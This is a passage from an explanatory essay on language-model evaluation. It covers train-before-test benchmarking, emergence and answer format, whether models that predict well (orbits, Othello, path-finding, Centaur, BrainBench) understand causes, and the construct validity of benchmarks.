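| GSM8K, written answers | 19.1 | 0.5 |

The gaps of 1.4 points or less are not statistically significant. If newer models knew more, or had memorised the facts in the test, we would expect them to lead in both formats. Their lead on MMLU therefore seems to come mainly from skill with lettered options rather than from knowledge.

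The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not separate format from ability on that test. A model that trains on 600,000 mathematics problems may well learn some mathematics. If so, the newer models' lead was partly a real difference in ability, which the older models closed by learning mathematics during fine-tuning. The estimate is also imprecise. In a further analysis, the newer models' lead on GSM8K after adjusting for training on the test task was 0.0 points, with a standard error of 3.2, so a true difference of 6 points in either direction would also be compatible with the result.

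The method assumes that each model gets enough practice for any earlier practice to stop mattering, which may not always be true. On MMLU-Pro, the version with ten options, fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, and the lead remained significant. Most of the practice questions had four options, so models got little practice in answering "F" or "G". When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the test to four options per question, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 to 1.6 points, which was no longer significant. A small lead also remained on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition-style problems. Either the practice wasn't close enough to the test or the newer models really were better.

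Comparing models at equal pretraining compute also leaves out a practical gain. Llama 3 8B used about as much pretraining compute as Llama 2 70B and does about as well, but it has roughly a ninth as many parameters, so it takes much less compute to run.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some tests, small models do no better than guessing, and scores start to rise only above a certain model size. Researchers call this *emergence*. It makes a large model's abilities hard to predict from those of smaller models, and models below that size appear to lack the ability itself.

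Practice lowered the amount of pretraining compute at which the older models' MMLU scores began to rise. Before any fine-tuning, this was about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, roughly the scale of Pythia-6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, it was about $5.6 \times 10^{20}$, the scale of Pythia-410M and about 23 times less compute. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variance in scores before the practice and 95% after it.

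Other researchers have argued that emergence comes from counting right answers, which hides small improvements in the probability of the right one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried a score that uses those probabilities, and the sudden rise on MMLU remained. It largely disappeared when they dropped the lettered options and compared the probabilities of the answers themselves. So much of what emerged with size on MMLU was probably the ability to answer by letter. Some of the smaller models already had knowledge that this format could not reveal.

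This does not show that every sudden improvement is due to format. The experiments on emergence covered two tests, and practising for GSM8K may again have taught the ability itself.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue for giving all models the same preparation before a test, because nobody can reliably detect or forbid practice with a type of task. They use the example of the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, for which runners who had trained at high altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban such training, and athletes everywhere took it up.

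Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to 24 benchmarks and 61 models of 70 million to 14 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they trained every model on the same set of up to 50,000 practice items. They tried three learning rates, kept the version of each model that did best on a separate set of items, and then tested it. In all, they tested 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each pairing of model and benchmark.

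They used *Kendall's τ* to measure how well two benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models. If there are no ties, τ is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Without fine-tuning, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically disagreed about which model was better in 24% of cases. After fine-tuning, it was 0.76, and they disagreed in 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Natural Questions Open, in which models write answers to factual questions, had an average τ of 0.23 with the others before fine-tuning and 0.74 afterwards. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, a kind of practice that takes much less compute, raised the average across all benchmarks to 0.61.

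Practice also brought rankings by loss closer to rankings by benchmark. The researchers measured each model's loss per byte on Wikipedia articles, questions from the Stack Exchange websites and summaries of scientific papers, all from 2025, after the models were released. The average τ between the loss and benchmark rankings rose from 0.48 to 0.74 when models had practised on both kinds of material.

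Even the loss before fine-tuning predicted the benchmark rankings after it, with a τ of 0.78 for models without post-training but only 0.51 for models trained to follow instructions. This difference supports the earlier suggestion that post-training weakens the link between loss and other abilities. The results also suggest that loss can rank models with different training data, at least when the models differ greatly in size and have all practised the task.

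### One ability, or one difference in size?

Zhang and colleagues also asked how many separate abilities the 24 scores reflect. They used principal component analysis, which finds the single number per model that accounts for as much of the variation in the scores as possible. If the benchmarks measured only one ability, this number would account for all the variation. It accounted for 70% before fine-tuning and 86% afterwards. Among Qwen models, it accounted for 93% after fine-tuning.

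In their interpretation, one underlying factor mostly determines how well models can do after practice, and many of the apparent specialities in ordinary scores come from uneven preparation. A model that looks unusually good at mathematics may simply have practised more mathematics problems.

That is a reasonable reading of the change from 70% to 86%, but the change is weaker evidence that language models have only one general ability. If a school gave 24 different tests to children aged 5 to 15, older children would do better on nearly all of them, and a single number would account for most of the variation, even though reading and arithmetic are separate abilities. Compute probably has a similar effect in this study. It correlates strongly with the single number, and more of it could improve many distinct abilities at once.

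When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, agreement between benchmarks was much lower.

| Parameters | Average τ without fine-tuning | Average τ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
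| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Fine-tuning helped in every group. But for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still put only 64% of pairs of models in the same order (chance would give 50%). Zhang and colleagues expected lower agreement among models of similar size, because size is the main difference between models. Some groups are small, so their figures are rough. Still, someone choosing a model often has a fixed budget and compares models of about the same size, and for that choice one benchmark remains a poor substitute for another.

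### Potential and performance

People who ask a model questions use it as it is, without fine-tuning it first. If model X scores 50% and model Y scores 70% before fine-tuning, they might score 75% and 74% after it. A ranking made after fine-tuning would then put X first, even though someone who just wanted answers would be better off with Y.

Zhang and colleagues accept this. They say their method measures potential, ordinary testing measures performance, and neither replaces the other. Ordinary testing shows whether a model is ready to use, while potential matters to a developer choosing a model to train further. A hospital with 5,000 labelled records, for example, might sensibly choose X. Zhang and colleagues add that companies often adapt models before using them, and that no benchmark exactly matches a particular use, so a ranking that carries over to other tasks is useful.

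This answer is convincing for people who will train the model themselves, but less so for those who can't. Some providers of commercial models make fine-tuning difficult, and many newer benchmarks come without practice items. Zhang and colleagues blame the providers for the first problem, which may be fair but doesn't help anyone compare those models. Neither study included models with more than 70 billion parameters, so we don't know how much of the difference between today's leading systems comes from practice.

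Equal practice does not cancel out contamination either. The model that had memorised 200 of the 1,000 word problems would still know their answers after all the models had practised on the same new problems. To remove both advantages, a tester would have to fine-tune all the models on the same practice items and then test them on problems that none of them could have seen.

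## Does predicting results well show an understanding of what produces them?

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules predict where Mars will be next month almost perfectly, but they don't explain why its path is an ellipse or predict how a cannonball flies. Isaac Newton later derived Kepler's ellipses from general laws of motion and gravity, which also apply to the cannonball. The two accounts would get nearly the same score on a test that hides some of a planet's future positions. But only Newton's could answer a new kind of question, such as how strongly the sun is pulling on Mars tonight, because Kepler's doesn't include forces.

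Someone who says that a model "understands" planetary motion may mean that it predicts orbits accurately, that it can apply what it learned from orbits to other problems, or that something inside it corresponds to the real causes. A held-out score is direct evidence only for the first claim, so the other two need separate evidence.

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION calculates the distance as $\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. LOOK-UP has the better claim to understanding if understanding consists of doing well on the test, but EQUATION has the better claim if understanding depends on internal structure, because it represents how distance depends on time. To make predictions for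 the moon, EQUATION would need only a new value for gravity, while LOOK-UP would need a new table. Chen and colleagues don't take sides, but they want people who make claims about understanding to specify which kind they mean.

### A model trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the design used in language models, to predict the motion of planets, as Kepler did. They used Newton's laws to simulate solar systems with up to ten planets and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. The model had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million such records to predict each next position from the earlier ones.

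The transformer was excellent at predicting planets' positions in solar systems it had not seen. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, meaning that they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. This $R^2$ is less impressive than it sounds because a planet moves little between observations. Just repeating its last position gives a squared error about 650 times smaller than guessing the average position on its orbit. But the transformer's error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

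To find out whether the model could use Newton's mechanics, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict forces. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. Then they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find the law of gravity that its predictions implied, they used *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, with the two bodies' masses and the distance between them as the variables. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws.

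| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. Symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers, so these shouldn't be read as the model's theories, but they do show that its predictions followed no simple law. The same search recovered Newton's law for all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, so a flaw in the search doesn't explain the model's results.

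One could object that the force can't be calculated from an orbit alone. A light planet and a slightly heavier one follow practically the same path around the sun, but the force on the heavier one is greater. Vafa and colleagues largely dealt with this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance changed within an orbit. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the resulting formula, $m_1/e^r$, was simpler but still wrong.

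Three general language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took a smaller version of the test. Their training data had certainly covered gravity. Each model was given an orbit of 450 points, with the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the force at the others. Most of the results were poor. However, the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and much stronger models have appeared since.

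### Inferring assumptions from new tasks

Force is only one of the quantities a Newtonian could calculate, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. A learner with only a few examples has to extrapolate, and its assumptions affect how it does so.

The idea is easiest to see in the board game Othello, where different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Suppose a tester labels every possible board 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, fine-tunes a model on 100 games with their labels, and then asks it to label other games. No answer is correct for a board that the examples did not include. But a model that treats a game as a board position should give the same label to any two games that reach the same board. The tester repeats this with 100 sets of random labels. If $\phi(x)$ is the board after the moves $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ is the model's label for it after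 fine-tuning on the examples $D$, the two measures are

$$R = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$

$$D_{\text{diff}} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

A model that labels everything 0 has a perfect $R$, so the tester also needs $D_{\text{diff}}$, which measures whether the model distinguishes different boards. Orbits have no finite list of states, so Vafa and colleagues instead compared the orbit model's extrapolations with those of a predictor given the true state. The orbit model often made similar predictions for systems in very different states and different predictions for systems in nearly the same state.

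The Othello results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. A transformer trained to predict moves chose a legal one 99.9% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored 0.70 for $R$ and 0.62 for $D_{\text{diff}}$. The same model without that pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84, so pretraining seems not to have improved the model's grasp of the board, or even to have harmed it. But pretraining helped considerably when the researchers fine-tuned both versions to answer real questions about the board.

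| Question about the board | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or white pieces? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more pieces in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more pieces on the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Random labels may be an unfair test of what a model has learned about boards. For most sensible questions, similar boards have similar labels, and a learner that expects this gets a low $D_{\text{diff}}$ on random labels even if it represents every board perfectly. It should still get a high $R$, but the transformer's was only 0.70. Across the designs that Vafa and colleagues tested, those that did better on the probe also tended to answer the three questions better, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97.

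They suggest that the models had learned which moves were legal rather than the whole board. When they fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the reconstructed board frequently matched those on the real one. This explanation is plausible, because predicting legal moves requires no more than that. It also shows that the method is limited, because the tester has to propose a description of the world, and a poor result shows only that the model doesn't extrapolate according to that description.

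Other researchers look inside the model. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examined two models that had learned to predict what happens next in the video games Breakout and Pong. Simple linear formulas could recover the state of the game fairly well from the models' internal activity, and altering that activity changed the predictions in the expected way (with a correlation above 0.95). The models therefore had a partly correct internal model of the game and used it to make predictions. But the position of a ball is visible on the screen, unlike a gravitational force.

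### The better predictor can be the worse physicist

The orbit model may have failed because of how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. When training begins, the tokens for neighbouring positions are no more closely related than any other two tokens. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the trained model in *From Kepler to Newton* and found that its internal representation of the tokens matched their true positions only roughly ($R^2$ = 0.86). A model that represents positions this inaccurately would struggle to work out the distance to the sun, and would struggle even more with a force that depends on the square of that distance.

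Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates. They added noise to the earlier positions, so that the models learned to cope with small errors, and varied how many positions each model received. From the activity of a model that received 100 positions, which they call Keplerian, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). From a model that received two positions, which they call Newtonian, they could read the forces almost perfectly (0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

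Newton's laws explain why two positions make such a difference. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) + \vec a(t)\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\vec a$ is the acceleration that gravity causes. The model already has the two earlier positions, so to predict well it must work out the acceleration. The researchers limited it to two positions because they already knew the form of the law, so it is generous to say that the model discovered Newton's mechanics. Their data also made the problem easier, since the sun had the same mass in every system. And being able to read a force from a model's activity doesn't show that the model would use it on a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested.

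The Keplerian model predicted orbits better, which is the most important result for anyone who relies on held-out scores. An ellipse fitted to 100 noisy positions is more reliable than a force calculated from two. A tester who ranked the models by their error on unseen orbits would prefer the one that represented forces less accurately, just as LOOK-UP can score higher than EQUATION on a test.

A good internal model can still make later training more effective. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained some transformers to predict both the state of a Rubik's Cube and the moves that solve it. The state of the cube was easier to read from these models' activity, and they improved more when the researchers then rewarded them for correct solutions, especially on harder cubes.

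### A path that the model never learns to find

The orbit model predicted well but failed on a new task. In an experiment from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, models failed even on the task they had trained for, although they predicted most of its tokens perfectly.

The task is to find a path through a network shaped like a star, with several arms that meet only at the centre. Suppose the centre is point 7, and one arm goes from 7 to 3 to 9 and another from 7 to 4 to 2. The model is given the connections in random order (4→2, 7→3, 3→9, 7→4), along with the start, 7, and the goal, 2. The right answer is 7, 4, 2. A person would find the connection that ends in 2, see that it begins at 4, and then see that 4 connects to 7.

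During training, the model predicts each token of the answer given the correct tokens before it, which is called *teacher-forcing*. It can predict what follows 4 by finding the connection that begins with 4, without using the goal, and the same method works for every later step on a longer arm. Only the token right after the start is difficult, because 7 connects to both 3 and 4, and choosing between them requires tracing the path back from the goal.

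The model quickly learns the trick, and after that it learns nothing about tracing paths backwards from the later tokens. It could still learn from its mistakes on the difficult token, but they provide very little information. Tracing a path back takes several operations in a row, and if one is wrong, the answer is usually no better than a guess, even if the others are right. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there are 100,000 combinations to search. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* proves, under certain assumptions, that the time needed to find the right combination grows exponentially with the number of steps.

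The researchers trained several models, including GPT-2 Large and Mamba, on 200,000 examples. The models learned these examples perfectly, but on new networks of the same shape they found the right path about as often as they would have by choosing an arm at random, which is 20% of the time with five arms. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, as they would if they had learned only the trick.

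This failure would look mild in an ordinary held-out score. If each arm has four points after the centre, a model that guesses the first and gets the other three right predicts 80% of the tokens correctly but solves only a fifth of the problems. Its average loss is 0.58 bits per token, because the loss is 2.32 bits for the guessed token and zero for the other three.

Two changes to the training helped. When trained to write the path backwards from the goal, even models without pretraining solved the task, since each step back has only one possibility. Hiding the earlier answer tokens stopped the trick from working. Some models then learned to solve the easier networks, but most could not fit even the training examples. Both results suggest that these model designs can represent the solution and that the usual training kept the models from learning it.

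It is uncertain how far this applies outside the star-shaped task. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* conjectures that models may learn to write dull stories for a similar reason. A writer has to plan a backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it, but a model in training is given both before it predicts the resolution. A later paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), explains that Bachmann and Nagarajan, who devised the task, offered it as a counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task. One counterexample would refute that idea, but it wouldn't show which useful tasks have the same structure.

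### Predicting what people choose

The laws behind orbits are known, so a tester can compare a model with them. Nobody has an equally good theory of human thought, so it is harder to tell whether a model that predicts people's behaviour has captured what produces it. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presented a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychological experiments. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, the data covered more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 experiments, and the model predicted choices with up to 64% accuracy. The critical commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that the model predicted people's responses better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

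Centaur also made good predictions for people and tasks that were not in its training data. *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, from Helmholtz Munich, where Binz works, describes Centaur as combining a transparent explanation of thought with reliable prediction, which earlier models could not do. The evidence that it predicts behavior is much stronger than the evidence that it explains thought.

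In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still did much better than the psychological models, but it might have inferred the task from what remained. Liu and Ding (2026) therefore went further in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best. In one, a participant decides whether to plant trees in two gardens, pressing one key to accept a tree and another to reject it, and learns which kinds grow well in each.

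Liu and Ding altered the text in three ways. The first version removed the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw and chose. The second removed everything except the choices, leaving only a list of key presses. The third kept the record but replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse in all three versions. Centaur still predicted better than the psychological models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two of the four when it had only the key presses.

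Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial regularities, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices. The result with the list of key presses supports this well. Nobody could tell from such a list that the task was about trees, so beating a psychological model on these tasks doesn't require knowing what the participant was doing.

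The misleading order to always press J is weaker evidence. Centaur had to predict what the participant would press, and the record showed that the participant did not always press J. A sensible human observer would conclude that this person was ignoring the order and predict accordingly. Deleting the instructions has a similar problem, because the record of the garden task contains a good deal of information about the task, including the points that the participant would have gained by accepting a tree.

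*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, since it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any sufficiently regular data, whether or not the data came from people. This is a good reason not to infer a mechanism from a close fit, but it doesn't fully explain success on experiments that were absent from the training data. To succeed on those, a model must have learned something that carries over between tasks, though it might be as simple as a tendency to repeat the last rewarded choice.

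Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times also differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, which describes findings by the psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues. Centaur responded at superhuman speed and recalled more digits than people do, according to O'Grady's (2025) news story for *Science*, but a model that had learned why people forget should have forgotten digits too.

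The best evidence for Centaur comes from letting it make its own choices. In the two-step task, a first choice usually leads to a particular second set of options, where the participant may win a reward. Some people repeat whatever was last rewarded, while others consider where each first choice usually leads. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes how Centaur's simulated players divided into these two groups, with some in between, in much the same proportions as real players. Matching the variety of people's strategies is harder than predicting an average choice, but the model could also do this without choosing for the same reasons as people.

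Binz and colleagues also see "tremendous potential for guiding the development of cognitive theories" in Centaur. Most of the criticism doesn't affect this more modest claim. If Centaur correctly predicts a choice that a psychological theory doesn't, researchers can look for what the theory is missing, whether or not Centaur works like a mind. Liu and Ding themselves say their results don't invalidate the general approach, but show that testers should include unusual cases.

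### Predicting the results of research

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, which tests the ability to predict experimental results using summaries of articles from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. A test-taker sees two versions of a summary, with the same background and method but different results, and has to choose the real one. Human experts took the test online. A model counts as choosing the version to which it gives the lower perplexity. In an example from *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), the original had a perplexity of 1.46 and the altered version 2.17, so the model chose correctly.

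Language models did better than the experts, and a model with extra training on neuroscience did better still. A model was more likely to be right when its two perplexities were further apart, so the gap worked as a measure of confidence. A researcher could therefore rely on the confident predictions and check the others.

A model could score higher because it saw the articles in training, unless the test uses only articles published after its training data ends. Even then, the altered summaries may contain clues to which version is real, as HellaSwag's wrong endings do.

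*Beyond Human-Like Processing* reports that models trained on scientific text with its order reversed also did very well on BrainBench. No scientist could learn neuroscience by reading articles from the last word to the first, so a model can evidently beat experts by learning in a very different way. This makes it harder to interpret the score as understanding in the human sense. The paper concludes that language models are general learners of patterns, whether or not the patterns resemble human language. Their predictions are just as useful, and reversed text still contains the information about which findings go with which methods.

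In another study, *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), known as PRECOG, models predict scores rather than choose between results. The forecaster reads a written description of a new test and how it will be run, then estimates the score a certain language model will get, without running that model on the test. It might make an accurate estimate by working out which parts of the test are hard, or just by knowing that models usually get about 60% on tests of this kind. To show more than knowledge of typical scores, it has to predict more accurately than someone who guesses the average score on similar tests. It must also not have read the results, which authors normally publish in the same paper as the description.

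If good predictions come from understanding, a good explanation should help a forecaster. *Predictive Credit* (2026) tested this on 144 cases from machine-learning experiments. One model had written explanatory notes, and another forecast the results using either a description of the case, the matching note instead, or a note from another run of the same task.

| What the forecaster saw | Average error | Results within the forecast range |
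|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.0826 | 50% |
| Matching note | 0.0831 | 58% |
| Note from another run of the same task | 0.0820 | 57% |

The differences in average error were too small to distinguish from zero. The notes may have helped the forecaster choose better ranges, but a note about another run helped almost as much, so any benefit probably did not come from explaining the particular case. This was a rerun, done with a different forecasting model after the results were known, and it can't show that explanations never help.

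Tests that ask for forecasts of future events have no published answers to leak. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Suppose 10 of 100 possible events occur. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, and saying 10% every time scores 0.09. A forecaster who picks out 20 events, 8 of which occur, and gives each of those 20 a 40% chance and each of the rest 2.5%, scores 0.0675. Most of the improvement over 0.25 comes from knowing that such events are rare, which takes no insight into any of them. Experienced human forecasters are therefore a much better comparison than chance.

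Even excellent forecasts can leave out the causes. A falling barometer predicts rain, but holding the needle still won't prevent it. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher James Woodward, for whom understanding a system means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. BrainBench tests whether a model can identify the result the researchers found. A model could do that well and still be bad at predicting what they would have found with twice the dose, which BrainBench doesn't test.

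### Following the rules of an invented language

The examples so far might suggest that models learn only superficial regularities. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of that view, in which all of a model's behaviour comes from such things as which words tend to occur together. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, and people often use it to mean a language model that only recombines word patterns from its training text.

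The researchers described fictional languages with rare or unknown features and asked models to write in them, without giving any examples. Suppose a language repeats every noun and puts the verb last, so that "the dog buried the bone" becomes "dog dog bone bone buried". That sequence is extremely unlikely in ordinary English, so a model that writes it must have used the instruction's meaning rather than just continuing familiar sequences.

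Mentioning a feature in a prompt can make a model more likely to use it, so one group of tasks compared mentioning a feature with telling the model to use it. In a second group, models had to disregard normal similarities of meaning. In a third, they had to produce translations that keep the relations between words but look completely different. The five systems were GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without post-training, and a Qwen model with and without written reasoning. Each produced 50 answers for each rule.

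At least one model clearly followed each rule, and most models followed most of the rules. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. The Llama model's responses moved less in the expected direction than the other models' did, but Zimmerman and colleagues argue that the strong view fails even for models of this type.

This is good evidence against the strong view, which a single clear counterexample is enough to refute. The paper reports only the initial results for some of its rules, and it states that it is not evidence of understanding equal to a person's. A language model can also do more than copy word patterns and still lack a correct model of the world. The Othello models had learned more than which moves tend to follow one another, since they could answer new questions about the board, but their reconstructions of it still contained mistakes. A model could likewise follow the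 rules of an invented language and still get the law of gravity wrong.

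## How can one check that a prediction test measures what its name says?

Developers often name a test for language models after an ability, such as reasoning or common sense. The name can be wrong even if the scores are accurate. On HellaSwag, for example, models chose the right continuation for most questions without seeing the opening text. To justify a name, a developer needs evidence beyond the score, and psychologists have two well-developed accounts of what that evidence should be.

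### A network of correlations

Psychologists have no perfect measure of anxiety against which to check a new anxiety test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) therefore propose checking the test against everything a theory of anxiety predicts. They call the relations the theory describes a *nomological network*.

They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Further studies could separate the two. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety would explain this pattern, but ambition would not.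 Psychologists call it *convergent* evidence when researchers find the correlations a theory predicts, and *discriminant* evidence when correlations it does not predict are absent.

On the causal account, a test measures anxiety only if anxiety exists and causes the differences in scores. Cronbach and Meehl require less. They let researchers adopt a construct because its predictions hold, though researchers can never prove it correct. If anxiety does cause the scores, the predicted correlations should appear, so a missing correlation counts against the test on either account.

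A failed prediction does not show what went wrong. If two anxiety tests disagree, either one may be faulty, or the theory may be wrong to treat anxiety as a single thing. Cronbach and Meehl let researchers choose which part to revise, but researchers whose predictions keep failing have to give up the claim that the test measures the construct.

### An argument from score to use

The psychologist Samuel Messick set out a broader account in 1989 and summarised it in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). In this account, validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from scores and the uses they make of them, including the social consequences. A test can fail by leaving out part of the ability or by letting something irrelevant affect the scores. What counts as irrelevant depends on the purpose, so the same scores can be good evidence for one use and misleading for another.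 A science exam in difficult English gives poor readers low marks that don't reflect their knowledge of science, but the reading demand is relevant if an employer uses the marks to fill a job that involves reading scientific papers.

Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies to machine learning. The tester writes out every step from the answers to the conclusion or decision, then checks the evidence for each step. Suppose a hospital wants to use a model to summarise patients' notes because the model scored 90% on a medical exam. The hospital is assuming that the model would do as well on other exam questions, that its correct answers came from medical knowledge, that it can apply this knowledge to untidy notes, and that doctors will make fewer mistakes with its summaries. The causal account covers only whether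 medical knowledge produced the answers, so the exam could be a valid measure of that knowledge and the hospital's decision could still be a bad one.

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that this account uses one word for two incompatible concerns. The objection is partly about terminology, but it also matters in practice because evidence about what a score means may be of little help in deciding whether to act on it.

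### Do benchmarks need a network?

In his March 2026 paper, Freiesleben argues that tests of broad abilities in language models need a network first. He objects that the argument account doesn't help a developer decide what "reasoning" is. She can check every step from a score to a conclusion about reasoning only if she knows what reasoning should be related to. Kane himself accepts that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network.

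Freiesleben's example uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a psychological theory of how human mental abilities are related. It places narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism, under broad abilities such as reasoning. The developer would write a test for each task and check that its items are representative and that its scores agree with another test of the same task. She would then combine the tests into a reasoning score and check whether it correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence, as the theory predicts. If the results don't fit, she has to revise the tests or the theory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because methods for validating benchmarks are still immature. He also points out that such networks of related abilities should be easier to test with models than with people, who seldom have time to take dozens of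 tests.

The strongest objection to Freiesleben starts from the fact that this theory is about people. He calls it only a starting point, and starting there keeps "reasoning" close to its ordinary meaning. But according to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ilić and Gignac tried something similar. They sorted the tasks on a public leaderboard by the abilities in this theory and could not get an acceptable fit to the scores of 591 models. One could blame the tasks, since nobody had designed them for this purpose, but if researchers always do that, they never test the theory.

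Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, reports that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with a network, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. This suggests that benchmark developers will also find the advice hard to follow, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

Many test developers may not need a theory of the ability they test. Someone choosing a model to fill in tax forms can test models on tax forms without a theory of reasoning. Freiesleben followed the argument account in an earlier paper with Zezulka, and he now says that such work either concerns narrower constructs, such as weather forecasting, or uses a network for complex ones. His conclusion is convincing for benchmarks that claim to measure broad abilities. A developer who calls her test "reasoning" leads people to expect that models that do well on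 it will also reason well elsewhere, so she should say where and check that they do. If she claims only that the test predicts success with tax forms, an argument with good evidence for each step is enough.

### What developers do

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how developers justify their benchmarks. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. Of these articles, 2,189 had "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in their titles or abstracts. A language model screened these and kept 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each article, covering what it claimed to measure, its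 tasks, scoring and conclusions.

| Weakness | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 22% |
| A definition that other researchers dispute | 37% |
| Items chosen at least partly because they were easy to obtain | 39% |
| A required output format that may itself be difficult for models | 21% |
| No statistical test or estimate of uncertainty | 84% |
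| No evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to | 47% |
| No comparison with a similar benchmark | 65% |
| No comparison with a more realistic setting | 69% |

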